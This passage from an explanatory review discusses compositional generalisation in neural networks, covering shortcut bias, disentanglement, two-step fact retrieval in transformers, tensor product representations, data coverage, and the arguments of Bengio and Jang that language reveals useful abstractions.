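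The other failure of Lippl and Stachenfeld's kernel models, shortcut bias, shows up on the context task. If training leaves out every case in which feature 1 indicates category 2 and feature 2 indicates category 1, three kinds of case remain. In context 1, where feature 1 decides, the answer is category 1 in two of the three. In context 2, where feature 2 decides, it is category 2 in two of the three. A model can therefore get two-thirds of the training data right from the context alone and memorise the rest. This shortcut is always wrong on the cases left out. The kernel models scored either 100% or 0% on those cases, depending on depth and the type of unit.

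They then trained ordinary deep networks, including convolutional networks and vision transformers, on versions of these tasks made from images of digits or everyday objects. On addition, the predictions for new pairs were again too small by a roughly constant factor, which came closer to 1 with larger training sets. It also came closer to 1 when the two digits were placed further apart in the image, which made the internal representation less conjunctive. On the hardest version of the context task, the networks scored below chance, as expected if they used the shortcut.

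The theory describes the direction of errors in models well beyond kernel models, but it doesn't bound the size of those errors in deep networks, and Lippl and Stachenfeld haven't tested it on large language models. It also assumes that features stay fixed, so a network that learns new features during training could in principle avoid both the additive limit and the leak.

### Why disentanglement is not enough

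In the worked example, the features for colour and shape were perfectly separate, and prediction still failed at c = 1. This helps explain why the networks that Montero and colleagues tested in 2021 failed to draw unseen combinations even when given perfectly disentangled values. The decoder, which turns the network's internal code into an image, can build conjunctive features again in every layer.

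A follow-up, *Lost in Latent Space* (Montero, Bowers and colleagues, 2022), showed that the encoder, which turns an image into a code, can fail too. The training set excluded every image with a square in the right half, but included squares on the left and other shapes on the right. Networks with highly disentangled codes typically drew the missing images with the object in the correct place but the wrong shape, such as an ellipse instead of a square. The codes were already wrong, having shifted towards those of combinations in the training set. The same thing happened when Montero and colleagues removed the decoder and trained the encoder to predict the position, shape and other factors of each image. A code can therefore be disentangled for all the training images but not for new ones.

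The networks did draw some unseen combinations correctly, such as a new pairing of floor colour and wall colour, or of an object's shape and a background colour. Each factor in these pairs controls its own part of the image, so the network can learn two separate mappings. Shape and position, by contrast, jointly determine the same pixels. A given pixel is white only if this shape, at this position, covers it, and adding a value for shape to a value for position can't determine that. Montero and colleagues conclude that a network has to learn how factors combine to produce an image, and not just what the factors are. This fits the kernel theory, in which a model can extrapolate sums but not interactions.

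Sometimes the decoder fails rather than the encoder. Tonnaer's thesis on disentanglement reports that one type of encoder often gave sensible codes for unseen combinations even though the decoder reconstructed the images poorly. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) cites studies that disagree on whether disentanglement helps. Lippl and Stachenfeld suggest that the studies may disagree because their results are sensitive to minor design choices. This is plausible, since changing the depth of Lippl and Stachenfeld's own models could turn a score of 0% into 100%.

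### Facts that only one step can reach

A network adding numbers or drawing shapes uses all the parts at once, but in reasoning it often has to find one fact before it can look up the next. Suppose it has learned that Ada's mother is Beth and that Beth was born in Leeds. To say where Ada's mother was born without writing out the intermediate step, it has to retrieve "Beth" and then use that to retrieve "Leeds".

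Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, trained transformers on single facts and on two-step questions that combine two of those facts. They kept training long after the networks had fitted the training data, because networks sometimes begin to generalise only then, which is known as grokking. The networks learned to answer new two-step questions if both facts had already appeared in other two-step questions, but failed if the facts had only appeared alone.

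A transformer can fail to combine two facts because of where it stores them. It processes its input in a fixed series of layers, each with its own weights. Wang and colleagues found that the early layers look up the first fact and the later layers look up the second. A fact that often serves as the second step in training is therefore stored in the later layers as well. A fact that appears only on its own is stored just in the early layers, because training doesn't require it in the later ones. If Beth's birthplace is such a fact, the network can't use it to answer where Ada's mother was born. By the time the network has identified Ada's mother as Beth, the computation has passed the layers that store Beth's birthplace. The network can't chain these two facts even though it stores both and has learned to chain others.

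This account also predicts that networks should have no problem combining facts they can look up at the same time. To decide which of two people is older, a network can look up both ages in its early layers and compare them in later ones. On comparisons like this, Wang and colleagues' transformers did generalise to facts that had appeared in training only on their own.

One remedy is to use the same weights in every layer, so that any fact is available at any step. Writing down the intermediate answer also works, since the network then starts again from its first layer. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) notes that transformers with shared weights can answer unseen two-step questions after enough training. But it also found that grokking (late success on a test) and the two-step mechanism can each occur without the other. Grokking is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned to combine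 facts in general.

### Tensor products with small vectors

The failures so far might suggest that networks never learn to represent parts separately from their roles. Testing this requires knowing what such a representation would look like as a vector. Smolensky gave a precise answer with tensor product representations, which bind a filler such as John to a role such as agent by multiplying their vectors.

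Take John = (1, 2) and Mary = (3, 1) as fillers, and agent = (0.6, 0.8) and patient = (0.8, −0.6) as roles. The role vectors have length one and are at right angles. Multiplying each entry of a filler by each entry of its role gives a small grid, written here row by row:

John ⊗ agent = (0.6, 0.8 / 1.2, 1.6)

Mary ⊗ patient = (2.4, −1.8 / 0.8, −0.6)

"John loves Mary", without the verb, is the sum of the two grids:

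(3, −1 / 2, 1)

Multiplying each row by the agent vector and adding up the products identifies the agent. The first row gives 3 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 1 and the second gives 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2, so the result is (1, 2), the vector for John. The patient vector gives (3, 1), the vector for Mary, in the same way. "Mary loves John" has a different grid, with rows (2.6, 1.8) and (2.2, −0.4), whereas adding the vectors for John and Mary would give (4, 3) for both sentences.

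Recombination is built into the construction. Even if Mary has only ever been a patient, the grid for Mary as agent is well defined, because it depends only on two vectors the system already has.

### Symbolic structure in trained networks

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, looked for this structure in networks that nobody had designed to have it. Their method, called DISCOVER, works as follows:

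1. Collect the vectors that a trained network produces for many inputs.
2. Choose a hypothesis about the roles, such as each letter's position in a list.
3. Find filler and role vectors, and one linear transformation, that make the tensor product formula match the network's vectors as closely as possible.
4. Put the formula's vectors in place of the network's own, and check whether the network still gives the right answers.

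The first experiments used small networks that copy, reverse or interleave lists of up to six letters. The formula could replace a network's own encoding with little loss when its roles recorded each letter's position from both ends of the list. Average accuracy was then at least 97% for every combination of four architectures and three tasks. Accuracy was poor with a single role for all letters, which records the letters but not their order. A scheme based on neighbouring letters also did worse than the two-ended one, although it has 729 roles rather than 21, so the good fit doesn't come just from having many numbers to adjust.

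McCoy and colleagues then applied the method to GPT-OSS-20b, a language model from OpenAI, on six tasks in arithmetic, logic, computer code and grammar. When they replaced the model's vectors for the task input at every layer, accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of the unmodified model's. They could also edit the structure. For the sentence "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they subtracted the vector for "polite" as a description of the object and added the one for "polite" as a description of the subject. The model then responded as if the sentence had described polite economists. Across 31 kinds of edit, it gave the intended answer 90.3% of the time on average. The success of these edits is stronger evidence than a good fit because it shows that the model's behaviour depends on the structure.

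McCoy and colleagues tested whether the formula had merely memorised a separate, unrelated vector for each pair, such as cats-as-subject. They left some pairs out when fitting the formula, then checked whether it could predict them from the filler and the role. If the network's vectors for the pairs were unrelated, the formula could only guess which filler went in which place, and for an input with n missing pairs it would have a 1 in n! chance of success (1 in 6 for three pairs). It did much better than this for almost all the networks, though not for GPT-OSS on arithmetic.

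These results show that ordinary training can produce representations with reusable parts, which Fodor and Pylyshyn thought connectionism couldn't explain. But the parts are somewhat imprecisely encoded. McCoy and colleagues trained a separate network to reconstruct a sentence from the vector that a language model assigns to its full stop. The network reproduced 71% of complex sentences exactly from vectors in the middle layer of GPT-OSS, and 96% from the formula's cleaner versions of those vectors, which it had never been trained on. McCoy and colleagues take this to mean that networks approximate symbol systems without fully implementing them.

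McCoy and colleagues suggest that networks did so badly on tests such as COGS because they may develop compositional representations only for the combinations they have met. They illustrate this with word2vec, an early method that gives each word a vector and became known for results such as king − man + woman ≈ queen. Word2vec is just a table with an entry for each word, so if "queen" never appeared in training, nothing would make its entry fit the pattern. The relationship among the words would be real, but because it came from training on all of them, it wouldn't extend to a word left out.

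McCoy and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis and haven't tested it on language models. It is consistent with their evidence, because they left pairs out only when fitting the formula, not when training the networks. The experiment therefore shows that a network encodes familiar pairs uniformly, but not that it would encode an unfamiliar pair in the same way. Similarly, the outputs of the kernel learner with c = 1 match the additive rule exactly on the three training cells, and only the fourth cell reveals that it has learned something else. Still, a transformer computes the vector for a new sentence with the same weights it uses for familiar ones, so one would expect at least some of the structure to carry over.

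### Coverage and scale

If networks build compositional representations only where training requires it, broader training should help. Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025) tested this in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, using artificial tasks made from a set of modules. Each module is a set of weights for a small network, and each task is the network formed by adding a few modules together. A network with no special structure receives an input and a description of the task, and has to produce that task's output. The test uses combinations of modules that were absent from training.

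With 16 modules and up to three in each task, the network reached an R² of 0.95 to 1.00 (1 means perfect prediction) on the new combinations. Larger networks did better, even though they had more room to memorise. The number of training tasks needed for a good score grew more slowly than the total number of tasks. Redhardt and colleagues also prove that a solution exists whose size grows only in proportion to the number of modules, whereas a network that memorised every combination would have to grow exponentially. The proof doesn't guarantee that training will find the compact solution, but training usually seems to have found it in these experiments.

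Only some kinds of extra data help. The network can't learn a module that is missing from training, and modules that occurred only rarely also lowered the score. The combinations in training must also be connected. Suppose prices are the sum of an amount for colour and an amount for shape, and training shows red and green only on squares and circles, and blue and yellow only on triangles and stars. Raising the amounts for red and green by 5 and lowering those for squares and circles by 5 leaves every training price unchanged, but makes a red triangle cost 5 more. The network can't tell which version is right from more examples of the same kind, but a single red triangle would be enough.

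Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, varied the amount and diversity of image data separately and found that generalisation depended on diversity rather than amount. Networks trained on more combinations of concepts came to represent an image as a sum of one vector per concept. The paper proves that, given this structure, a few combinations are enough for perfect generalisation. Two widely used image models, DINO and CLIP, did better than chance on new combinations but were far from reliable, which suggests that they have this structure only in part.

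Redhardt and colleagues similarly found that when a network succeeded on new combinations, they could identify which modules the task used from a weighted sum of the network's internal activities. When it failed, this information had faded in the deeper layers, even if the input had stated the modules explicitly. Across four image generators, the ease of reading off the requested concepts this way accounted for 49% to 76% of the variation in success between types of prompt.

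They also varied how they described the task to the network. Descriptions in words worked, as did examples and a list of modules scrambled by a random but reversible transformation. Any description that preserved the information was enough, although some needed a larger network. This counts against the idea that recombination requires language-like input, at least when training covers the tasks well. The experiments leave open whether language helps when coverage is poor, as it usually is outside the laboratory, where researchers can't check coverage because they don't know what all the modules are. Covering many factors may also require many examples. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026) cites analyses in which the number of examples that an undivided network needs tends to grow with the number of dimensions of the task. Dividing the network into modules can reduce this number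 if the division matches the task.

### Building the structure in, or training for it

Another option is to give the network tensor products from the start. Civelekoğlu and Prémont-Schwarz (2026), in *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization*, designed a layer that represents each object as a sum of role–filler products and can query them. For example, it can find the yellow object among several in memory and retrieve its shape. It first scores each object O by r · O · f, which measures how well the filler in role r (here colour) matches f (yellow). It then multiplies the matching object by the vector for the role "shape", just as multiplying by the agent vector recovered John. A learned transformation can then change the result and bind it to a new role.

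In the test, which resembled that of Montero and colleagues, the network had to replace one property of an object with that of another object. The training data left out red squares, squares on the right, or large objects on the right. On these held-out combinations, the new layer had a lower error than an ordinary attention layer (the main component of a transformer) or a residual network, another standard design. Its error was still lower when Civelekoğlu and Prémont-Schwarz made two factors interact.

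The test conditions favoured the new layer, though. Civelekoğlu and Prémont-Schwarz supplied the factors by hand, already sorted into roles, so the network never had to find them in an image. The task then required swapping one filler for another, which the layer is built to do. The interactions, such as an extra number equal to size plus position, were much simpler than the way shape and position jointly determine pixels. The experiments also used a single layer, so it isn't known whether the advantage would hold in a deep network. They do show that a suitable built-in structure can make up for missing combinations once the factors are known.

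An and Du (2026), in *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model*, kept the ordinary architecture and changed the training objective. They applied the principle of compositionality to a network's internal states instead of to meanings. They trained a small operator to predict the state for a whole phrase, such as "jump twice", from the states for its parts. The operator's average prediction error is called the homomorphism error (a homomorphism is a mapping that preserves the way things combine). A low error means that one rule for combining states works for all the phrases.

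Small transformers were trained on commands similar to SCAN's with at most two verbs and tested on commands with five to twelve, so this mainly tests productivity. Inserting up to 15 meaningless words into the training commands lowered accuracy from about 47% to 42% and raised the homomorphism error for words like "twice" from about 0.002 to 0.012. Across the noise levels, a curve fitted to the error accounted for 73% of the variation in accuracy. Increasing the network's depth from one layer to ten hardly changed anything. This is consistent with Redhardt and colleagues' finding that size helps when the training data cover enough of the task.

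An and Du then added the error to the quantity that training minimises. The rise in accuracy on the longer commands was statistically significant (p = 0.023), but they don't state its size. Their measure of the error also has a weakness. In the penalised training, the "state for the whole phrase" is the average of the states for its two parts, which an operator that receives both parts can always predict perfectly, however the network represents phrases. The penalty may therefore have helped for some other reason, for example by keeping the internal states small and regular.

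## Bengio's argument from the structure of language

Built-in structure helps a network recombine parts once somebody knows what the parts are. Civelekoğlu and Prémont-Schwarz could specify these parts by hand because their task involved only a few properties of simple objects. Nobody can list the factors of the everyday world by hand. In *The Consciousness Prior*, Bengio (2017) suggested that ordinary sentences show what form good factors take, and that a network could find such factors itself if its training favoured that form.

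In this context, a prior is an inductive bias. Bengio uses "consciousness" to mean only what a person is aware of at a given moment and can report in words, and does not address the subjective feel of experience.

### The argument in six steps

1. A sentence names only a few concepts. "If I drop the ball, it will fall on the ground" involves little more than a person, a ball, an action and the ground.
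2. Such a sentence can still be very probably true, and can make a definite prediction.
3. The knowledge that people can put into words therefore consists largely of strong relations among a few variables at a time. Its mathematical form is a sparse factor graph.
4. Raw data don't have this form. It is hard to find a rule that predicts one pixel of an image from three others. Whether knowledge is sparse depends on the variables used to express it.
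5. A learner that chooses its own variables, and that training pushes towards sparse, strong relations, should therefore arrive at variables like the ones people name.
6. These variables recombine well, because each piece of knowledge involves only a few of them and still holds when the rest of the situation is new.

Bengio presented this as a theory to be tested and reported no experiments. He added the factor graph in December 2019, when he revised the original 2017 version. The pixel comparison in step 4 comes from *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition*, a longer treatment that Goyal and Bengio released in 2020 and revised in 2022.

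### From a large state to a sentence

The theory describes a learner with two internal states, one large and one very small. Someone who walks into a kitchen takes in the tiles, the light, the hum of the fridge and a hundred other things, thinks "the kettle is boiling", and perhaps says so. In Bengio's notation, x is what the learner observes at time t, h is the large unconscious state, c is the small conscious state and u is the utterance:

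h(t) = F(x(t), h(t−1))

c(t) = C(h(t), c(t−1), m(t−1), z(t))

u(t) = U(c(t), u(t−1))

The network learns all three functions. C is a bottleneck that uses attention to select a few elements of h. The selection depends on the previous thought, the memory m and random noise z, so the same kitchen can prompt different thoughts. Only the contents of c can enter memory.

Because of the bottleneck, an element of h must mean something by itself to be useful in a selection of four or five. If the fact that the kettle is boiling were spread across thousands of entries in h, no selection that small could carry it. Language can also encourage meaningful elements if a simple mapping links c to the sentences of a human teacher, because each element of c is then more likely to match a word or short phrase. Bengio calls this a weak form of supervision, since nobody labels the elements directly.

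Bengio identifies conscious states by whether people can report them, so the link between conscious states and sentences is partly a matter of definition. His substantive claim is that the reportable part of thought has a special statistical form.

### What a sparse factor graph saves

A factor graph writes a joint probability distribution as a product:

P(V₁, …, Vₙ) = f₁(S₁) × f₂(S₂) × … × fₘ(Sₘ) / Z

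Each S is a subset of the variables, each f assigns a number to every setting of its subset, and Z scales the result so that the probabilities add up to 1. The graph is sparse if every subset is small. A factor is strong if it assigns much higher numbers to some settings than to others, so that some of its variables predict the rest.

A table with a probability for every joint state of 20 true-or-false variables needs 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 entries. Twenty factors, each covering three of the variables, need 20 × 2³ = 160 entries in total. In 10,000 training examples, at least 99% of the joint states never occur, but each of a factor's eight settings occurs 1,250 times on average.

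A smaller case shows how an unseen state gets a probability. Suppose a commuter keeps a record for ten days. It rains on four of them. She takes an umbrella on two of the rainy days, and the bus is late on one of the other two. She has never had rain, an umbrella and a late bus on the same day, so a table of frequencies gives that state a probability of zero. Now let one factor link rain to umbrellas and another link rain to the bus:

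f₁(rain, umbrella) = 2/10 = 0.2 (the share of all days)

f₂(rain, late) = 1/4 = 0.25 (the share of rainy days)

P(rain, umbrella, late) = 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05

With the factors scaled this way, Z is 1. The commuter has seen rain with an umbrella and rain with a late bus, which is enough to estimate that all three occur together on one day in twenty. The estimate is sound as long as the bus's lateness doesn't depend directly on the umbrella. If it did, the umbrella and the late bus would belong in one factor, and that factor would contain a setting she had never seen.

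Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, with one term for each small group of variables. Lippl and Stachenfeld's kernel models produce similar sums, with similar limits. Grass and its colour belong in one factor, because grass is nearly always green. The setting (grass, red) never appears in training, so the graph gives no good estimate of how likely red grass is. But it can still be used to infer what would follow from red grass. For example, the factor for horses eating grass doesn't include colour, so it applies unchanged.

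### Why these variables and not others

According to step 5, a preference for sparse relations will lead to the concepts people name. The commuter's record shows how this might work. Suppose a learner replaced "rain" with a variable D that is true when exactly one of "rain" and "umbrella" is. This loses no information, since the learner can still work out whether it is raining from D and "umbrella". But the factor for the bus now needs three variables (D, "umbrella" and "bus") instead of two. The more a learner mixes its variables, the larger its factors become, so a preference for small factors favours "rain".

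Sparsity alone would go too far, because it would favour fully independent variables. These need only factors of one variable each, which makes the graph as sparse as possible, and Goyal and Bengio note that it is easy to transform dependent variables into independent ones. They point to a family of image generators whose top-level variables are independent by design. Those variables generally don't correspond to any word or short phrase, while many units in slightly lower layers do. Bengio therefore wants factors to be strong as well as small. "Knife" and "fork" are separate concepts, but they are strongly related, which is why "she was eating with her knife and fork" is a likely sentence. The lecture slides *Towards Compositional Understanding of the World by Agent-Based Deep Learning* (Bengio, 2019) make the same point with a ball and a hand.

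Strong, sparse relations needn't be interesting. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have nearly the same colour, so "this pixel matches the one beside it" meets both conditions, and step 4's claim that pixels lack such rules is too hasty. Bengio recognised a version of this problem. If training rewarded the attention mechanism for predicting one variable from another, it would always pick a pair where the prediction was trivial. He didn't settle on the right objective, but suggested rewarding thoughts that help the learner act, along with some pressure towards variety. This leaves a serious gap in step 5, because the preference that is supposed to lead to human concepts includes a notion of usefulness that the theory doesn't supply.

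### One factor for many objects

A standard factor graph has separate factors for separate variables. A factor learned for dropping a ball therefore does not apply to dropping a phone, which has its own variables. In the lecture *From Conscious Processing to System 2 Deep Learning*, Bengio (2021) moved from the ball to the phone and then to an invented object, a "ZOG". Listeners expect a ZOG to fall even though they have never heard of one.

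This requires different objects to share factors. Goyal and Bengio contrast "if John is hungry, he looks for food" with a general rule for any X who is human and hungry, which they call a schema or factor template. With 100 objects and three true-or-false variables for each (held, let go, on the ground a moment later), separate factors need 800 entries in total, while a shared factor needs eight, however many objects there are.

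But sharing a factor too widely gives wrong answers. A helium balloon, for example, rises when somebody lets go of it, so the learner has to identify what kind of thing it is dealing with. It also has to track which object each value belongs to. Bengio addresses both problems by attaching a key to every value that passes through the bottleneck.

The key works as a variable's name. Suppose the learner predicts that the ball will be on the floor, and then sees it on the table. A separate key lets the learner match the prediction to the outcome, notice the error and learn from it. If the name and the value were mixed together, "ball on floor" and "ball on table" might look like unrelated facts. Like the role vectors in Smolensky's tensor products, keys record which variable a value belongs to.

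The key can also carry a type. Attention compares a query from the receiving part of the network with the key of each available item. A part that predicts falling might send out a query for solid, heavy things. If the scores for a ball, a sound and a smell are 4, 0 and 0, the standard formula (raise e to each score and divide by the total) turns them into weights of 0.96, 0.02 and 0.02, so the result is almost entirely the ball's value. Goyal and Bengio compare this to a function in a programming language that accepts only arguments of a certain type. Any object whose key fits can fill the slot, including one that has never filled it before. They add that ordinary attention lacks types with sharp boundaries, definite choices in place of weighted mixtures, and a way to reason about which pieces of knowledge to combine.

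### What Goyal and Bengio add

Goyal and Bengio put sparsity into a longer list of inductive biases, which they think deep learning needs in addition to more data and computing power. The examples here are simplified:

| Assumption | Example |
|---|---|
| High-level variables are causes and effects | The cat knocked over the vase |
| Changes in the data come from interventions on a few variables | Somebody locked the door, so the usual route is closed |
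| Knowledge is general and applies to many instances | Hungry people look for food |
| Each relation involves few variables | A dropped ball falls |
| Relevant causal chains are short | I'm locked out because I forgot my keys this morning |
| Context and goals shape perception | In a dark kitchen, the tall shape is the fridge |

Their case for causal variables again starts from language. Sentences typically have agents that act, objects they act on, and verbs for the actions. A causal model contains more information than a joint distribution. Altitude and average temperature are correlated, and one can write their joint distribution starting from either. But moving up a mountain lowers the temperature, while heating the air doesn't change the altitude.

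Goyal and Bengio describe an experiment from 2019 that uses this asymmetry. Two variables, A and B, take N values each, and A causes B. One model stores P(A) and P(B given A), and the other stores P(B) and P(A given B). Both fit the original data equally well. The researchers then changed how often each value of A occurred, without changing how B depends on A. With N = 10, the first model has to relearn only the 9 free numbers in P(A), while the second may have to relearn all 99 of its numbers. In simulations, the first model adapted faster, most clearly over the first 10 to 30 new examples. With enough data, both models recovered completely. The right variables and relations therefore matter most when new examples are scarce, as they are in combinatorial generalisation.

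The assumption about interventions also resolves the problem with red grass. People can usually explain a change with a single sentence, such as "somebody painted the grass". On this view, painting overrides the relation that normally makes grass green and leaves every other relation intact, so the grass still grows in soil and horses may still want to eat it. A combination that had zero probability in training may still be understandable if it is one small change away from familiar situations. Goyal and Bengio also observe that when people can't explain a change briefly, they coin a new word that makes the explanation short. This makes the assumption hard to refute, because any long explanation can be taken as a sign that a word is missing.

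Finally, Goyal and Bengio use global workspace theory to explain where the bottleneck comes from. The theory, developed by the cognitive scientist Bernard Baars, holds that the brain consists of many specialised modules working in parallel. These modules compete to write to a small shared workspace, and the brain broadcasts its contents to all of them. Goyal and Bengio think this forces the modules to develop a common code. For example, a module that plans an escape must be able to use the message "there is a fire" whether it came from sight or smell. With a common code, one module can replace another as the source, and modules that never worked together before can exchange information.

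Goyal and Bengio connect the size of the workspace to the sparse factor graph. If each relation involves only a few variables, then reasoning needs only a few at a time, and a small workspace is enough. But a creature with a small workspace could only learn relations among a few variables, even in a world where most relations involve dozens. They also suggest that evolution may have enforced sparsity by limiting working memory. If so, human knowledge is sparse partly because of how humans think, which weakens the evidence that the world suits sparse models. Bengio does call the learner's distribution a very rough approximation of the world.

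### Language as a teacher

The argument so far uses language as evidence about which concepts are good. Five years before *The Consciousness Prior*, Bengio (2012) also argued in *Evolving Culture vs Local Minima* that people learn high-level abstractions mainly because other people guide them with words.

Bengio's argument begins with local minima. A network learns by small adjustments to its weights, and it can get stuck at a point where no small adjustment helps, although a much better solution exists elsewhere. Bengio assumed that brains also learn by small adjustments. He cited experiments in which networks that started from different random weights all ended up computing different functions. Training the layers one at a time beforehand led to much better solutions, which random starts didn't seem to reach. When researchers trained all the layers together from scratch, adding layers could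 make results worse. Abstract concepts need many steps of computation, so Bengio concluded that a single person is unlikely to discover them by chance.

The situations that bring a concept like "Riemann integral" to mind (a lecture, a page of symbols, a sketch of thin rectangles under a curve) hardly resemble one another, so a learner without help has little reason to group them. A teacher provides the grouping by using the same term in each one. In Bengio's mechanism, two people look at the same scene, one says something about it, and the other tries to predict those words from the scene. To succeed, the listener has to form internal features that track what the speaker was talking about, which doesn't require copying connections from one brain to another. With a richer language, the speaker can also describe a danger that isn't present.

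The other half of the theory concerns where the abstractions come from. If people search separately, the rate at which they find good ideas grows only in proportion to their number. Recombining parts of different ideas can speed up the search far more. For example, an invention with ten parts and ten options for each has ten billion possible designs, but if people can judge each part separately, they need to try only 100 options and can then combine the best ones. Bengio thought that language lets people recombine ideas in this way, although he conceded that in practice the value of an idea depends on which others accompany it.

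The evidence about local minima is weaker now that engineers routinely train networks with hundreds of layers from random weights. But the idea that words can guide learning doesn't depend on that evidence. Even a learner that never gets stuck in a local minimum may have several solutions that fit its data equally well, and a word can indicate which one to prefer.

### Jang's stronger thesis

Bengio treats language as a clue to good abstractions and as an aid to learning them. The robotics researcher Eric Jang makes a bolder claim in *To Understand Language is to Understand Generalization* (2021), that the structure of language is the structure of generalisation.

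Jang takes five abilities that Hupkes and colleagues distinguished in language models and finds each of them in a block-stacking robot that doesn't need to understand language. Systematicity is stacking familiar blocks in a new arrangement, and productivity is building a taller stack. Substitutivity means treating a block of a new colour like any other. Localism means ignoring objects on the far side of the room. Avoiding overgeneralisation means not stacking a cylinder as if it were a cube.

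He then compares words to disentangled concepts. A network that has separate codes for colour and object has a grammar of two-word phrases, such as "red grass". English lets speakers ask for much more, such as grass that is red in the sun and purple in the shade, with a horse eating the red part. If large language models have learned this structure from text, Jang argues, engineers can "bolt" it onto other systems. The language model would form the core, with small adapters to convert images or robot commands into its input and to convert its output into actions.

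His best evidence is a robot that he and his colleagues trained. It could put a bottle in a tray although it had never seen the two in the same scene. It received its instructions as vectors that a language model assigned to sentences. The team had also tried to specify tasks with videos of people, but for years this failed for new tasks, until they trained the video vectors to match the sentence vectors.

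Jang predicted, with a confidence of 0.7, that within five years (by December 2026) a model that used knowledge from internet-scale text would hold the record on a vision benchmark that doesn't involve language, such as ImageNet classification. The prediction is unusually concrete for a thesis of this kind, but it isn't a sharp test of the thesis. ImageNet's test images come from much the same distribution as its training images, so a model could set the record without being good at recombination. The wording also leaves unclear whether captions on web images count as internet-scale text.

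The thesis goes further than the evidence. The block-stacking examples suggest that language and action share a structure, but it doesn't follow that the structure belongs to language. A crow or a carpenter's apprentice might have it without learning it from words. The robot result shows that sentence vectors are a good way to specify tasks, but the essay doesn't compare them with plain codes for skills and objects. Redhardt and colleagues later found that scrambled task descriptions also worked if training covered enough combinations.

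Jang and Bengio both liken inductive biases to extra training data, but they draw opposite conclusions. Jang concludes that a large enough dataset makes such biases useless or even harmful. He would therefore rather let networks learn structure from text than build it in, and he objects to hard-coding formal grammars for the same reason. Goyal and Bengio accept that the benefit may shrink as datasets grow, but they care most about new situations, where data are always scarce.

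### What a short sentence leaves out

Steps 1 and 2 rest on sentences like the one about the ball, and that sentence is true only in normal circumstances. A dropped ball doesn't reach the ground if it is tied to a string, there is a table underneath, somebody catches it, or the speaker is on a space station. The truth of the sentence depends on many more variables than the handful it names.

Suppose a relation among three named binary variables also depends on ten unstated conditions, each of which holds 99% of the time, independently of the others. All ten then hold about 90% of the time (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.904), so a short sentence stating the relation looks reliable. A single factor that included all ten conditions would need 2¹³ = 8,192 entries instead of eight. But the failures are concentrated in unusual situations, and new combinations are often unusual, so the sparse relation would be least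 reliable in the cases that matter most for combinatorial generalisation.

The best reply is that people can also state exceptions briefly. "If it's tied to a string, it will dangle" adds one condition to the three variables. Ten such exceptions need 10 × 2⁴ = 160 entries, still far below 8,192. This reply works if the exceptions rarely interact, as seems true of strings and tables. It works less well in fields such as medicine, where the effect of one drug can depend on several others. So the argument is stronger as a claim about defaults with a few exceptions than as a claim that each sentence is a complete piece of knowledge.

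### Whether speech is sparse because it is costly

The limits of communication could also explain step 1, regardless of how the world is structured. Speaking takes time and listening takes memory, so people would keep their sentences short even if their knowledge were densely interconnected. Bengio himself, in his 2012 paper, describes communication as a noisy channel with very little bandwidth, on which only the most useful items are worth sending.

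Linguists have good evidence for pressures of this kind. *Systematicity between Forms and Meanings across Languages Supports Efficient Communication* (2026) builds on the finding that languages evolve under competing demands for accuracy and simplicity. *Linguistic structure from a bottleneck on sequential information processing* (Futrell and Hahn, 2025) derives language-like structure from a processing limit. Its measure, predictive information, is how much information the earlier part of a sequence carries about the later part. In simulations, codes that keep it low break messages into groups of roughly independent features, much as sentences break into words.

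Suppose a language describes each object in two words, half of all objects are red, one in ten is square, and colour and shape are independent. If the first word indicates whether the object is red and the second indicates whether it is square, the first word carries no information about the second. If the second word instead indicates whether exactly one of "red" and "square" applies, a listener can still work out from both words whether the object is square. But the first word now carries about 0.53 bits of information about the second, because "exactly one" follows "red" nine times out of ten.

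This result both weakens and supports Bengio's argument. It weakens step 3 because short units can arise solely because they make language easier to process, so they are weak evidence of how people store knowledge. But in the example, the boundaries between units depend on colour and shape varying independently in the objects, not on processing effort. The words of an efficient language would then be evidence of which features vary independently in the world, and those are the features a learner needs to recombine.

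The effort of communicating also can't explain step 2, because a short message takes little effort whether or not it is true. People can often communicate well enough in short sentences, which suggests that their concepts support strong predictions from few variables, even if they also rely on shared context.

### Limits that Bengio accepts

Bengio writes that conscious states are richer than sentences, and that visual imagery and art are difficult to put into words. Putting a thought into words loses information, and two listeners may fill in the gaps differently. Bengio later treated this loss in terms of information theory with Ji, Elmoznino and colleagues in *Sources of Richness and Ineffability for Phenomenally Conscious States* (2023). Language captures even less of what people know unconsciously. People can say "ride a bicycle" and reason about it, but they can't explain how they balance.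 Goyal and Bengio describe words as mostly pointers to this sort of knowledge, and they apply their assumptions only to what people can verbalise. The rest needs an ordinary network without those constraints. The networks of Montero and colleagues often failed to draw a known shape in a new position. This task seems to belong at least partly to what people can't verbalise, since the relation between shape, position and pixels is far from sparse.

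Language also probably developed late. Goyal and Bengio cite crows and their relatives, which reason surprisingly well without language, and Bengio notes that babies learn intuitive physics before they can talk. This counts against any view that recombination depends on having words, including the strongest reading of Jang's thesis. It counts less against the idea that language is evidence, because if the concepts came first and words developed around them, the words may be a good record of which concepts were useful.

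Finally, Bengio doubts that engineers can get the benefits by adding symbolic logic on top of a neural network. He thinks such a system might lose the ability to handle uncertainty, to let goals and background knowledge affect each step, and to generalise between similar concepts through distributed representations. The 2021 lecture adds that searching through possible inferences is too slow unless the system has learned where to look. He wanted attention-based networks that reason in small steps instead, although his work since 2025 gives explicit statements in natural language a much larger role.

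He recommended running the first experiments in small artificial worlds that contained no language. If a network with a narrow bottleneck found sensible concepts there, the bottleneck and the training objective would have to be responsible, because the network couldn't have picked up the concepts from human speech.

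## Networks built with language-like bottlenecks

Bengio and his collaborators began building networks with language-like bottlenecks in 2019, and most of the first tasks involved no language, as he had recommended. Some designs restrict which parts of the network receive the input, some restrict what information those parts can exchange, and some restrict how word order can affect the output.

### Modules that compete for input

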